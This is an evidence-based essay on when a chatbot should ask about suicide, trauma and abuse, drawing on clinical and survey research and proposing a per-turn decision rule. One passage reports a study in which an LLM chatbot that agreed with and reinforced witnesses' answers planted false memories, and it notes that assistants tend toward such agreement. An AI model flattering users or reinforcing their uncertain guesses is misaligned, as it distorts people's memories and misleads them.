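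These averages can hide people who react badly. Kivelä, Fiß and colleagues (2023), in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, sent questions to the phones of 82 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or attempts, four times a day for three weeks. Participants' mood ratings did not get worse on average, and 69% rated the experience as positive. But 22% said afterwards that the questions had worsened their mood, and 18% said the questions had affected their suicidal thoughts. People with more severe symptoms or post-traumatic stress disorder were more likely to report these effects. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, a similar study of 83 young outpatients in China, suicidal thoughts decreased on average, but the change varied from person to person. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026),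 in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 participants in a longer study. Some said a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, though there was no evidence that the prompts had led anyone to act on them.

The reviews compare asking about suicide with not asking, or the same people before and after being asked. None of them compares asking early with asking late, so they can't show whether order affects harm. Asking seems to do little harm on average, so a large average effect of order would be surprising. But the participants had agreed to take part in research, and most studies probably had safeguards, so the results are weak evidence about chat users who never agreed to an interview.

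### When people say no

Asking early helps only if people answer truthfully, and many people at risk deny having suicidal thoughts. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital records of 76 patients who had died by suicide, or in a few cases been left in a vegetative state by an attempt, while in hospital or soon after discharge. For 50 of these patients, the records showed what they had last told staff about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of the 50 had denied having any. Of the 76 patients, 21 had agreed with staff not to harm themselves.

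The 78% doesn't mean that most patients who deny suicidal thoughts are in danger. To judge how reassuring a denial is, researchers would also need to know what share of patients who did not die had denied such thoughts. Busch and colleagues had no comparison group to provide that figure. If that share was also 78%, a denial would not change the odds of suicide. If it was 95%, a denial would lower the odds by about a fifth, and an admission would raise them more than fourfold.

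Some of these denials may have been truthful. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, as Rudd and Bryan (2022) point out in *Finding Effective and Efficient Ways to Integrate Research Advances*, so a patient may truthfully say no in the morning and be in danger by the evening. Symptoms fluctuated similarly in the records that Busch and colleagues studied. This gives an assistant that talks to the same user over several days a reason not to treat one "no" as permanent.

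Some denials seem to be deliberate. Psychiatric News (2018) reports on 128 people who survived serious self-inflicted injuries and went to a trauma centre in Tennessee. 29% denied that they had attempted suicide, although psychiatric staff found the circumstances suspicious in about 40% of those cases. People who denied an attempt were more than ten times as likely to go home rather than into inpatient care. Some of the injuries may have been accidents, but the difference shows why someone who wants to go home might deny an attempt.

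Other signs can help, though none is specific to suicide. Busch and colleagues found that 79% of the patients they studied had been severely anxious or agitated in the week before their deaths. In *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment*, Berman examined the last 30 days of 157 patients who died by suicide and found that most had anxiety or agitation and sleep problems on record. But millions of people who sleep badly are in no danger.

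Admitting to suicidal thoughts is also a poor predictor of suicide. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found suicidal thoughts in 76.4% of the emergency cases among 1,000 psychiatric referrals, but these thoughts were only very weakly associated with later suicide. A "yes" is still a good reason to offer help.

If a patient denies having suicidal thoughts, Rudd and Bryan suggest that the clinician ask whether such thoughts come and go, when the last ones were, whether the patient's pain ever feels unbearable, and whether they feel like a burden on their family. The gradual approach begins with much the same questions about distress, so an assistant that asks directly about suicide early on can still ask them afterward.

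### Questions that invite a "no"

The wording of the question can undo the benefit of good timing. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* (McCabe, Sterno and colleagues, 2017) studied video recordings of 319 psychiatric appointments in the UK and found 83 exchanges about suicidal thoughts. In 75% of them, the psychiatrist's question invited a "no", as in "No thoughts of harming yourself?" Patients said no to 66% of these questions, compared with 43% of questions that invited a "yes", such as "Do you feel life is not worth living?" After a "no", the psychiatrist moved on to another subject.

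In McCabe and colleagues' study, patients said yes to 8 of 21 positively worded questions (38%) and 6 of 62 negatively worded ones (10%), a difference with a p-value of about 0.006 by Fisher's exact test. This suggests that positive wording made patients more likely to say they were suicidal, although McCabe and colleagues conclude that it did not. Psychiatrists chose their own wording, so they may have used the negative form with patients who seemed well, but patients' recorded symptoms did not significantly predict which form they got.

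The gap was even larger in an English emergency department. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) covers 46 recorded assessments of people who had come in because of self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Patients disclosed self-harm or thoughts of it after 2 of 26 questions that invited a "no" (8%) and 12 of 20 that invited a "yes" (60%, although the paper gives 65%). Open questions drew longer answers, often about mixed feelings that don't fit a "yes" or a "no".

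By these researchers' criteria, even the word "any" invites a "no". It appears in the Columbia screener's second question, "Have you actually had any thoughts of killing yourself?", and in Shea's own examples. The questions about such thoughts on the ASQ and the Columbia form for repeated contacts don't use it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this matters on a form, and "any" is a weaker hint than "You're not suicidal, are you?", but a designer loses nothing by removing it.

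In the emergency department recordings, clinicians usually asked about future self-harm near the end, together with next steps and discharge, and some asked what patients would do "if you went home now". A patient who wants to leave can easily tell which answer will let them leave. This may be a weakness of asking about immediate danger last, as CASE does. Patients may trust the clinician most by then, but they may also have the most reason to say no. Patients also struggled when clinicians asked them to predict whether they would harm themselves. One patient answered much more readily when the clinician asked if she was scared that she might.

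A chatbot could create the same incentive to deny suicidal thoughts by telling users that a "yes" will end the conversation or alert someone. Hiding these consequences would be dishonest. The assistant could explain them calmly and accurately before it asks, though that may also lead some users to deny their thoughts.

### What happens after a "yes"

A clinician can act at once when a patient reports suicidal thoughts. If the thoughts are current, staff who follow NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* (2020) keep the patient in sight, remove dangerous objects from the room and alert the responsible clinician. The patient cannot leave before getting an urgent, full mental health evaluation. Even patients who report only past thoughts have to stay for a brief safety assessment. If the patient is young, clinicians who follow NIMH's *Brief Suicide Safety Assessment* (2025) bring in a parent, who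 may know things the patient has left out. Clinicians can also arrange a hospital admission.

On its own, a chatbot can't see whether the user is alone, keep them in the room or confirm what they say with a relative. It can stay in the conversation, give the number of a crisis line and encourage the user to contact someone nearby. It can bring in a person only if its operator has arranged for one to be available, and that person may not know where the user is.

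The phone study by Kivelä and colleagues comes closer to a chatbot's situation, because nobody read the answers as they came in. The researchers told participants this at the start, made a safety plan with each person, informed the person's doctor, and phoned anyone who answered no questions for 72 hours. The reassuring averages come from people who had this support. Designers of an assistant that asks strangers about suicide without this support can't assume that its questions are equally safe, so they have to decide what help it will offer before deciding when it will ask.

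## When to ask about trauma and abuse

Delaying a question usually matters less with trauma than with suicide. A user whose father beat them thirty years ago is in no more danger tonight because the assistant hasn't asked about it. Ongoing abuse is the exception, and can be as urgent as suicidal thoughts. The assistant also needs less detail about trauma. A clinician has to know about plans and preparations to judge suicide risk, but the sleep assistant may only need to know that something frightening happened, so that it can suggest the right kind of help.

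There is good reason to ask whether trauma happened without asking for details, because describing it seems to upset people more than being asked about it. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes a study by Resick and colleagues of 100 women with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), who completed a three-day assessment before therapy. Only 8% found the questionnaires distressing or very distressing, compared with 19% for the clinical interview and 53% for talking about the trauma. Even so, 95% were willing to take part in something similar again. Because all the women had PTSD and were seeking treatment, the distress rates are probably higher than they would be among ordinary chatbot users.

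### How upsetting the questions are

*Does it hurt to ask?* (2015), a meta-analysis by Anna Jaffe and colleagues, is the main review of how people react to taking part in studies of trauma. Participants typically reported some distress straight afterwards, but it was not extreme. Most found taking part a positive experience and did not regret it, whether or not they had a history of trauma. In an account from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, one of the researchers concludes that answering such questions does not re-traumatise people. He adds that participants in a well-run study are somewhere safe and can stop whenever they like. A chatbot user can also stop, but may not be somewhere safe, for example if the person they are afraid of is next to them.

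Reactions vary widely around the average. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis in which about 25% of adults reported distress or unwanted thoughts after trauma research, with an interquartile range of 4.3% to 50%, so a designer can't predict how many users new questions will upset. People who already have symptoms of PTSD or depression seem to be at greater risk. In *Perceptions of Participation in Trauma Research Among Older Adults*, Gagnon, DePrince and colleagues (2015) found that people with more of these symptoms had stronger emotional reactions. Most people with serious trauma still cope well with research. In *Participation in Trauma Research*, Griffin, Resick and colleagues studied 430 survivors of domestic violence, rape or physical assault, and the vast majority tolerated the assessments very well.

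Most of these people knew what they had signed up for. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, students in Northern Ireland did not find questions about sexual trauma too personal, whether or not they had experienced it. The researchers think this may be because the advertisements had said what the study was about. The advertisements may have made the questions less of a shock, or the students most likely to be upset may have stayed away. Someone who asks a chatbot about sleep has not been told to expect questions about trauma, so they have had no chance to avoid them.

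As with suicide, this research is mostly about whether to ask, not when.

### Whether waiting for trust means never asking

Many clinicians would rather wait until a patient trusts them before asking about trauma or abuse. But the right moment may never come, and the patient may conclude that the subject is unwelcome. Two recent interview studies describe patients' and professionals' views on when to ask.

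Cull, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *How should trauma discussions be approached in maternity care?*, interviewed 12 maternity care providers, 7 people from voluntary organisations and 4 women with lived experience of trauma in the UK. The interviewees largely agreed that staff should raise trauma only when they have time to listen, never in front of a partner or young child, and should tell women beforehand that the subject will come up. They also thought many women would need several meetings before they felt safe enough to answer.

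The interviewees thought the first midwifery appointment was a poor time to ask, because it is short and full of closed questions. One midwife disliked going straight from an emotional disclosure to asking whether the woman had a dentist. People in all three groups liked the idea of a separate appointment about emotional health. They disagreed more about questionnaires. Some found one screening form clear and thorough, while others saw little point in its detailed questions about childhood when there was no help to offer afterwards. The lived-experience group had only four women, so the agreement on timing mostly reflects the views of professionals, though many of them had also experienced trauma.

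Wigle, Juando-Prats and colleagues (2026) found more disagreement in Toronto, where they interviewed 10 primary-care patients who had experienced trauma and 13 doctors and nurse practitioners for *Trauma-informed care for everyone*. Several providers hesitated to ask directly in case they re-traumatised someone. One thought most people would feel uncomfortable disclosing trauma to someone they had just met. But most patients wanted their provider to know, and one said doctors should ask more directly, because a patient is unlikely to volunteer the information if the doctor can't bring themselves to ask. Several patients would have accepted an open question as part of the medical history, which doctors usually take early on. A few preferred the provider to raise the subject and leave it open.

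These patients had volunteered to talk about trauma, so they may be more comfortable with direct questions than most. Their wishes are still compatible with the midwives' caution, because an assistant can ask one short question fairly early, accept any answer, and say that the user can come back to the subject later. Some of the people Cull and colleagues interviewed thought that even an unanswered question could make a later disclosure easier, as long as it was asked sensitively.

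People may not need much trust to answer a short question about abuse. *Using Qualitative Methods to Validate and Contextualize Quantitative Findings* compares two studies of young women in Swaziland. In one, female interviewers built strong rapport before asking about the women's first sexual experience. In the other, women answered recorded questions played by a computer. Just over a third in each study described the experience as forced or coerced. The researchers warn against a direct statistical comparison, and the women were not randomly assigned to the two methods. But if trust were essential for this kind of disclosure, we would expect far fewer women to have reported force or coercion to the computer.

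### From privacy to permission

Advice for clinicians suggests a sequence that an assistant could follow. The wording here is invented:

| Step | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|
| Privacy and time | "Are you somewhere private, with a few minutes to spare?" |
| Warning and reason | "I'd like to ask about frightening experiences, because they can affect sleep for years." |
| Permission | "Is that all right? I can still help with your sleep if you'd rather not." |
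| Limited question | "Has anyone ever made you afraid that they would hurt you? A yes or no is enough." |
| Response | "Thank you for telling me. I'm sorry you went through that." |
| Choice about detail | "You can say more if you want to, or we can go back to your sleep." |
| Ending | "I'll stop asking about this now. Would you like to know who you could talk to?" |

Privacy comes first because the user can't undo a disclosure that someone else has seen. A midwife can ask a partner to leave the room, but a chatbot doesn't know who else is there or who will pick up the phone tomorrow, so it has to ask about privacy. If the conversation will stay visible on the device, the chatbot should say so before the user answers. Time also matters because the user may have to leave soon, even though the chatbot has no next appointment. One therapist in the UK study said that staff with two minutes left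 should wait for another occasion to ask.

Warning people before asking about trauma or abuse gives them a chance to prepare or refuse. *Initial health assessments for newly arrived migrants, refugees, and asylum seekers* (Knights, Munir and colleagues, 2022) advises doctors to tell patients that difficult questions are coming and that they can choose not to answer. A school survey described in *Sex Differences in Problem Alcohol Use in High School* did this just before its questions on sexual violence, telling students, "You may also skip questions that make you uncomfortable."

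Some researchers go further and have people practise refusing. In *Maltreatment history, trauma symptoms and research reactivity among adolescents*, Chu and colleagues asked participants whether they had to answer everything, whether they could take a break, and whether they could say "pass". Only 3 of the 186 participants judged the study negatively. The practice may not be the reason, since there was no comparison group without it, but it would be easy to copy. An assistant could first invite the user to skip a harmless question, so that skipping feels normal when the sensitive questions come.

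*Applying Trauma-Informed Practices to the Care of Refugee and Immigrant Youth* (Miller, Brown and colleagues, 2019) recommends explaining to young people why the information would help, then asking whether a few more questions would be okay. It warns that forcing them to share too early can re-traumatise them. Therapists call the range of emotion a person can bear while talking the "window of tolerance".

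If the user refuses permission to ask, the assistant still doesn't know whether anyone hurt them. It should record the question as unanswered, since a later reader could mistake a "no" for a denial of abuse. The whole sequence is based on clinical experience, and no experiment reviewed here has compared it with asking directly, either with clinicians or with chatbots.

### Wording the first question

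Words like "abuse" can make the limited question less useful. Cull and colleagues' interviewees said that women may not think of their own experiences as abuse. *An Initial Test of the Tactic-First and Item-Order Hypotheses* (Anderson, Goodman and Ciampaglia, 2021) states that asking women in a questionnaire whether they have ever been raped misses at least half of the cases that more specific questions find. The Sexual Experiences Survey, the most common questionnaire on sexual victimisation, therefore describes what happened instead of using a label such as "rape".

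Each of its questions has two parts, a sexual act and a coercive tactic such as threats, force or constant pressure. Schuster, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2020) tested the order of these parts in *Does question format matter in assessing the prevalence of sexual aggression?*, using a similar questionnaire with 1,253 young adults in Germany. When the tactic came first, 85.7% of women reported at least one experience of victimisation, compared with 75.6% when the act came first. The 95% interval for that difference, calculated from the published counts, is about 4 to 16 percentage points. Among men, the rates were 49.8% and 43.9%, but the difference was not significant. The effect could still be the same size for both sexes, because the estimate for men is imprecise.

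The most likely explanation is better recall. People search for memories of coercion when a question begins with force or threats, but also recall consensual experiences when it begins with a sexual act. The order should matter most for incidents people remember less clearly, which is consistent with the results. When the question began with the tactic, 42.3% of women reported unwanted touching by a stranger who used or threatened force, compared with 23.1% when it began with the act. The share whose worst experience was rape hardly changed (31.9% and 30.2%). Schuster and colleagues had no independent record to check the answers against, so they could not rule out over-reporting.

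Clinton-Lisell and Anderson (2024), in *Between “You” And “Me”*, also measured how people felt. They randomly assigned 979 college students to one of four versions of the Sexual Experiences Survey, which used either "you" or "I" and put either the perpetrator's tactic or the sexual act first. Students disclosed most when the questions used "you" and began with the tactic. Questions that began with the tactic took more mental effort, and reading times suggested that students may have processed them more thoroughly. Completing the survey changed negative feelings very little, and those feelings did not differ between versions.

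This is among the best evidence that order can increase disclosure of abuse without making people feel worse. However, it concerns the order of words within a question, and it comes from students filling in a questionnaire. Nobody checked whether the extra disclosures were true. In a chat, an AI could apply the same principle by asking, "Has anyone ever made you afraid that they would hurt you?", which uses "you" and starts from the fear rather than from a list of acts.

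Anderson and colleagues tested the order of the questions. They gave 265 online workers a version of the survey that put the tactic first in every question. About half saw the questions in order from least to most violent, and the rest saw them in random order. In the first group, 56.2% reported victimisation, compared with 54.1% in the second. Order made no clear difference, though a sample this small could have missed a difference of several percentage points.

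Rising order did reduce skipping. Eighteen of 130 people (14%) skipped at least one question in rising order, compared with 38 of 135 (28%) in random order. The paper reports the second figure as 60%, apparently because the researchers divided by the 63 questions instead of the 135 people. The corrected difference is smaller but still significant (p ≈ 0.004). The random version also shuffled the smaller questions under each tactic, which may have confused people, so the result is only modest support for starting with milder questions.

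### If the user wants to say more

After a user answers "yes", the assistant should thank them and let them decide whether to go on. Knights and colleagues note that doctors don't need the full details to assess someone's mental health. One therapist in the UK study told staff to separate their own nosiness from what they need to know. The assistant should also keep to the user's own words. A maternity care provider worried about women who had never been much troubled by an experience until an insensitive conversation made them suddenly see it as abuse.

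Some users will want to tell the whole story, and then the order of questions can affect its accuracy. The most careful rules come from interviews with children who may be victims of abuse, where a court may have little else to go on. Michael Lamb and colleagues developed the best-known set, the NICHD protocol, at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development. The interviewer goes through these steps:

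1. Explain the rules. The child should tell the truth, can say "I don't know", and should correct the interviewer's mistakes.
2. Build rapport by talking about things the child likes.
3. Have the child practise by describing a recent harmless event, such as a birthday, from beginning to end.
4. Ask why the child has come to talk today, without naming the suspicion.
5. Ask the child to tell everything that happened, and then to say more about things they have already mentioned.
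6. Ask focused questions, such as where something happened. Yes-or-no questions come last, and only for essential facts that are still missing.
7. Thank the child and finish with a neutral topic.

An open question leaves the child to supply the facts from memory, while a yes-or-no question supplies a fact for the child to confirm. A child who isn't sure may guess, and the guess can then turn up in later answers as if the child had remembered it. Asking the yes-or-no questions last protects the earlier answers, as with the citizenship question on the census form.

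In a 2007 review, Lamb and colleagues reported that interviewers who followed the protocol used at least three times as many open prompts as those who did not, and about half as many prompts that offered options or suggested answers. This shows that the protocol changes how interviewers ask questions, but it is weaker evidence that children's accounts become more accurate, because in most real cases nobody knows exactly what happened. Rapport also seems to help with reluctant children. Irit Hershkowitz and colleagues (2014) found that suspected victims of abuse within the family made allegations more often under a revised protocol that emphasized rapport and emotional support more. The revision changed several things at once, so the timing of rapport may not explain the increase.

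A screening question reverses this order, because the user answers "yes" or "no" before giving any account. Starting this way is reasonable when the aim is to offer help and the question doesn't name a person or an event, but it would be a bad way to start an interview for a police investigation. If the user is a child, or an adult who may go to the police, a general-purpose assistant should listen to what they volunteer and leave detailed questions to a trained interviewer.

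### Leading questions and false memories

Adults are suggestible too, and one word in a question can change their answers to a different question a week later. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car crash. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other, and did not ask the rest about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 32% of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group and 12% of the others.

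Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with a language model in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*. They showed 200 people a video of a crime, then questioned most of them using a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot run by a language model. Five of the questions were misleading. People questioned by the language-model chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as a control group, and 1.7 times as many as people who took the survey. About 36% of their answers to the misleading questions matched the false suggestion, and the false memories were about as common a week later.

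The researchers had instructed this chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. Many ordinary assistants tend to agree with their users even without such an instruction, and a supportive one might well respond to a hesitant guess with "That must have been terrifying." The experiment shows that it is risky to combine leading questions with sympathetic agreement, but it tested memory for details of a stranger's crime, so it doesn't show that a chatbot could make someone remember abuse that never happened.

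The risk of suggesting abuse that didn't happen is greatest when a user has symptoms but no memory of abuse. Suppose someone writes, "I've always slept badly, and I don't remember much of my childhood." Both are common in people who were never abused, but an assistant that asks "Could someone have hurt you back then?" offers abuse as the explanation. It can avoid suggesting a cause by asking "What do you remember about sleeping as a child?" If the user then mentions an uncle who frightened them, the assistant can ask what happened with him, but it shouldn't suggest what he did.

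### Closing the subject

After a user describes being beaten, the assistant shouldn't move straight to a question about caffeine. It can say that it has finished asking about the subject, check how the user feels, and let them choose what to talk about next. In *The LifeStories project*, a Swiss study of people who had spent time in infant care institutions, researchers asked participants to rate their distress from 0 to 10 at several points. Of the 80 people with ratings, 7 reported elevated distress because of the study. The researchers arranged counselling for six participants, five of whom had just seen archived information from the original study. A chatbot could ask for the same rating, but it would also need someone to refer users to if their distress was high.

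Help has to follow a disclosure quickly. One patient in the Toronto study wanted someone to get in touch within a week of a "yes", and said that a doctor who did nothing with the answer was traumatic too. The UK interviewees wanted women to be able to find support without disclosing anything. An assistant can make this possible by offering the same information to everyone it asks, including those who say no or skip the question. If the abuse may be ongoing, the assistant should check that it is safe to show a helpline number first, because the abuser may read the phone.

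The user should also know what will happen to the answer. An asylum seeker quoted by Knights and colleagues found it hard "telling my story again and again" and was glad that the doctor already knew it. If the assistant can remember conversations, it can offer to keep a short note, such as "has experienced violence, doesn't want to discuss it", and let the user edit or refuse it. The next conversation can then start without the question, and the user can still raise the subject if they want to talk.

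## How a model should decide what to ask next

An assistant should usually ask about suicide as soon as a user hints at it, but it can wait for privacy and permission before asking about abuse that ended years ago. To handle both cases, it needs one rule that it can apply after every message. The rule proposed here draws on evidence from questionnaires, clinicians and a few chatbot studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

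### A rule for each turn

At each turn, the assistant can ask about a sensitive subject now, prepare the ground, leave the subject to the user, or stop asking and offer help. It goes through these checks in order and acts on the first one that applies:

1. If the user is in immediate danger, is getting more upset with each answer or has refused to discuss the subject, stop asking and offer help.
2. If something the user has said suggests danger now or soon, ask about it in this turn, in one plain question.
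3. If nothing suggests danger, but the answer would change the assistant's advice and the subject fits what the user came for, prepare the ground. Give the reason, ask permission, and ask the question only if the user agrees.
4. Otherwise, leave the subject to the user.

The assistant stays in the conversation after it stops asking questions. In an emergency, it may still have to ask which country the user is in or whether someone is nearby. If a new warning sign appears, the assistant can return to a subject the user earlier refused to discuss.

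Asking promptly about suicide has the best support, because reviews find that the question does little harm on average and many people never raise the subject themselves. Asking permission before a question about trauma is based on clinical advice and interviews. The order of the checks is a judgement about which mistakes are worse.

### What the assistant has to weigh

A warning sign matters because it makes a "yes" more likely. Roughly,

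value of asking now = chance of a "yes" × chance that the user admits it × good the admission would do − burden of being asked

Suppose that 2% of users who mention only bad sleep are having suicidal thoughts, compared with 30% of those who also say their family would be better off without them. Suppose also that 60% of the affected users in both groups would admit it if asked (all these figures are invented). Asking 1,000 users from each group would produce 12 admissions in the first and 180 in the second. The question burdens users about equally in both groups, so asking is far more worthwhile when a user has made the remark about their family.

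Bad sleep alone is a weak sign of suicide risk, though it can be the only sign that other people see. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her parents, her therapist or her best friend. Her parents had noticed her sleeplessness and anxiety but put them down to job hunting. Most people with those complaints are not suicidal, so an assistant that hears only about bad sleep should listen for further signs before it asks about suicide.

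Software that looks for signs of suicide risk will raise many false alarms, because few conversations contain such signs. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures exclude people who have such thoughts but never mention them.

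Out of 100,000 weekly users, 0.15% is 150 people. A hypothetical detector that found 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so only about one flagged user in eight would be a real case. A false alarm does little damage if it leads to a kind question, but it may do a lot if it leads to a call to the police. An assistant can therefore ask on fairly weak evidence, but its operator needs stronger evidence before alerting anyone.

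How much an admission helps the user depends on how it would change the assistant's response. If the assistant would give the same advice about sleep after a "yes" or a "no", the question only collects personal information and invites over-disclosure. This is also a reason to ask for no more detail than the next step requires.

Which questions are fair depends on the user's purpose. People who fill in a health questionnaire expect questions about mood and drugs, so the assistant can ask everyone those questions there, but someone who wants a packing list doesn't expect them.

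A user's age mainly changes whom the assistant should involve. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get a version with extra protections if they say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Parents with linked accounts can receive notifications in a few high-risk situations. An assistant can't count on those alerts, since *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that they did not work. It also shouldn't assume that a parent is the right person to tell, because a teenager who hints at abuse may be afraid of that parent.

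A message that seems harmless on its own can be worrying in light of what the user said earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In tests that imitated high-risk situations, the company's updates improved safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. The company does not give the starting rates, and the tests scored the model's responses, not when it asked questions. Keeping these notes also spares the user from repeating a painful answer. But a note about suicidal thoughts is very sensitive, so an assistant should have a clear reason to keep one.

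Signs of distress are harder to use. Users may write shorter answers because they are upset or just because they are busy, and the assistant can't determine which from the average reactions reported in research. It can ask, "Is it okay to keep talking about this?", and stop if the answer is no or unclear. This part of the rule is based on clinical practice, and no chatbot experiment described so far has tested it.

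Privacy depends on what the operator will do with the answer as well as who can see the screen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets users name an adult whom the company may notify. If automated monitoring picks up a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. For a user who has set this up, an honest "yes" to a question about self-harm can have consequences outside the chat, so some may answer differently.

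Finally, before the assistant asks a sensitive question, it should know what help it can offer. Human reviewers may not read the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to review. At a minimum, the assistant needs a helpline that works where the user is. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists 988 for the United States, Samaritans for the United Kingdom and an online directory for other countries.

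The kind of help a person needs also depends on their state at that moment. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* recommends making a safety plan, which includes ways to make one's surroundings safer, when a person feels a little steadier. Someone in crisis should contact a helpline or the emergency services first, so an assistant should not respond to "I might do it tonight" with a long planning exercise.

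### What delay costs

Preparing the ground takes turns, and some users leave at each one. Suppose that 10% of the remaining users leave after each warm-up question. After five such questions, the share still there is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%. To get as many truthful reports as by asking at once, the truthful share among those who stay must rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.59 = 1.69. In general,

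break-even factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share who leave at each turn)^(number of warm-up questions)

If 40% of affected users would tell the truth straight away and only 59% remain after five warm-up questions, 68% of those who remain would have to tell the truth to get as many truthful answers. If 60% would tell the truth straight away, the required share would be 102%, which is impossible. With the same dropout, no amount of trust can make up for the delay once more than 59% would tell the truth straight away.

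| Share who leave at each turn | 1 warm-up question | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.69 | 2.87 |

The table assumes that affected users leave at the same rate as everyone else. If they leave faster, as people with something to hide may, the factor has to be higher.

The experiments offer little evidence that warm-up questions can raise honesty by a factor of 1.69. In the DataACC experiment, people answered about 1.05 times as many questions when the order ran from least to most sensitive as when it was reversed, and that count included both true and false answers. The recorded psychiatric appointments suggest that better wording may achieve more without adding turns, so a designer should improve the question before adding five others in front of it.

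Postponing a sensitive question to another day can lose even more users than postponing it by a few turns. If 29.7% of users don't return, the loss d'Urso and colleagues saw after a week, the truthful share among those who do would have to rise by a factor of 1.42 to yield the same number of truthful answers. Ordinary users may be even less likely to return, since the people in that sample had signed up for a study.

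If a user hints at suicide, the model has even less reason to wait before asking about it. The user has already come close to the subject, so a direct question follows naturally and easier questions beforehand would help less. It is also worse if the user leaves before being asked, because they may be in danger and may not have seen a helpline number.

Warm-up questions are easier to justify in a research interview about past drug use. Of those who started the long AI telephone survey by Leybzon and colleagues, 57% finished, a loss of only about 0.5% per question if people left at a steady rate. At that rate, five warm-up questions would lose about 2% of participants. To make up for this, the share who answer truthfully would have to rise only from 60% to a little over 61%, which a modest gain in trust could achieve. The researcher can also recruit more people, although that won't correct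 the results if drug users are the ones who leave.

Both calculations count only truthful reports. A gradual approach may be worth losing some reports if it spares people distress, and a designer would have to decide how many to give up.

### Three conversations

Suppose a user in the United States tells the sleep assistant, "I've been awake half the night for a month. My wife would be better off without me." The second sentence could be a joke about snoring, but it could also hint at suicidal thoughts, so the assistant should ask about suicide in its next message. It can include the 988 crisis line in the same message so that the user sees the number even if they then close the chat. It might write, "I'm not sure how you meant that. Are you having thoughts of killing yourself? If you are, you can call or text 988 at any time, and I'm happy to keep talking here."

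If the user replies, "No, I just snore like a tractor," the assistant can accept that and ask about the snoring, which may well explain the bad nights. The mistake has led only to one awkward question. If the user writes, "Sometimes, yeah," the assistant should thank them and ask whether they are having those thoughts right now. If they are, it should stop exploring their history and help them reach a person. A "no" isn't final, so if the user later mentions giving away their dog, the assistant should ask again.

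Another user writes, "I can only sleep with the bedroom door locked. I've been like that since I was a kid." The habit may come from abuse, a burglary, or having noisy brothers. Nothing in the message suggests danger tonight, so the assistant has time to ask permission first. It could say, "I'd like to ask about the door, because it might change what I suggest. Is that okay, and are you somewhere private?" If the user agrees, it can ask, "What does locking it help with?", which leaves it to the user to name the cause.

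The user might answer, "My stepdad used to come in at night. He died years ago." That is enough for the assistant to suggest help for people who sleep badly after frightening experiences, so it doesn't need to know what the stepfather did. It can thank the user and ask whether they would like to say more or go back to sleep advice. But if the user writes, "My boyfriend gets rough when he's been drinking," the danger is current, and the assistant should ask in its next message whether the user is afraid of being hurt tonight.

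A third user writes, "I start night shifts on Monday. How do I switch my sleep over?" The assistant should ask when the shifts begin and end, then suggest a timetable. The user has given no reason to ask about mood or childhood, and the answers wouldn't change the advice. The assistant doesn't need to add a helpline number either.

A single message can change what the assistant should ask next. If the user says they have been taking a friend's sleeping pills with a few beers, the assistant has good reason to ask about drugs immediately, because alcohol and sedatives together can dangerously slow a person's breathing. It should ask which pills, how many and when, one question at a time. The subject is sensitive, but the user can easily see why it matters. Once the danger has passed, the assistant can return to the timetable.

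### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules cover how to respond to signs of suicide in much more detail than when to ask about it. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the assistant should be supportive and put safety first when the context strongly suggests a credible risk, even if the user hasn't mentioned suicide. It should help the user feel heard, explore what they are experiencing and point them to help, and it should never change the subject or quit the conversation.

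In one of the document's examples, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The model answer expresses concern and suggests a professional or a helpline but, as printed, doesn't ask whether the user is thinking of suicide. Offering help without asking also reaches users who would have denied suicidal thoughts. But the assistant learns nothing about the danger, and a user who wants the rope for moving house gets an odd reply. The proposed rule would keep the offer of help and add the question.

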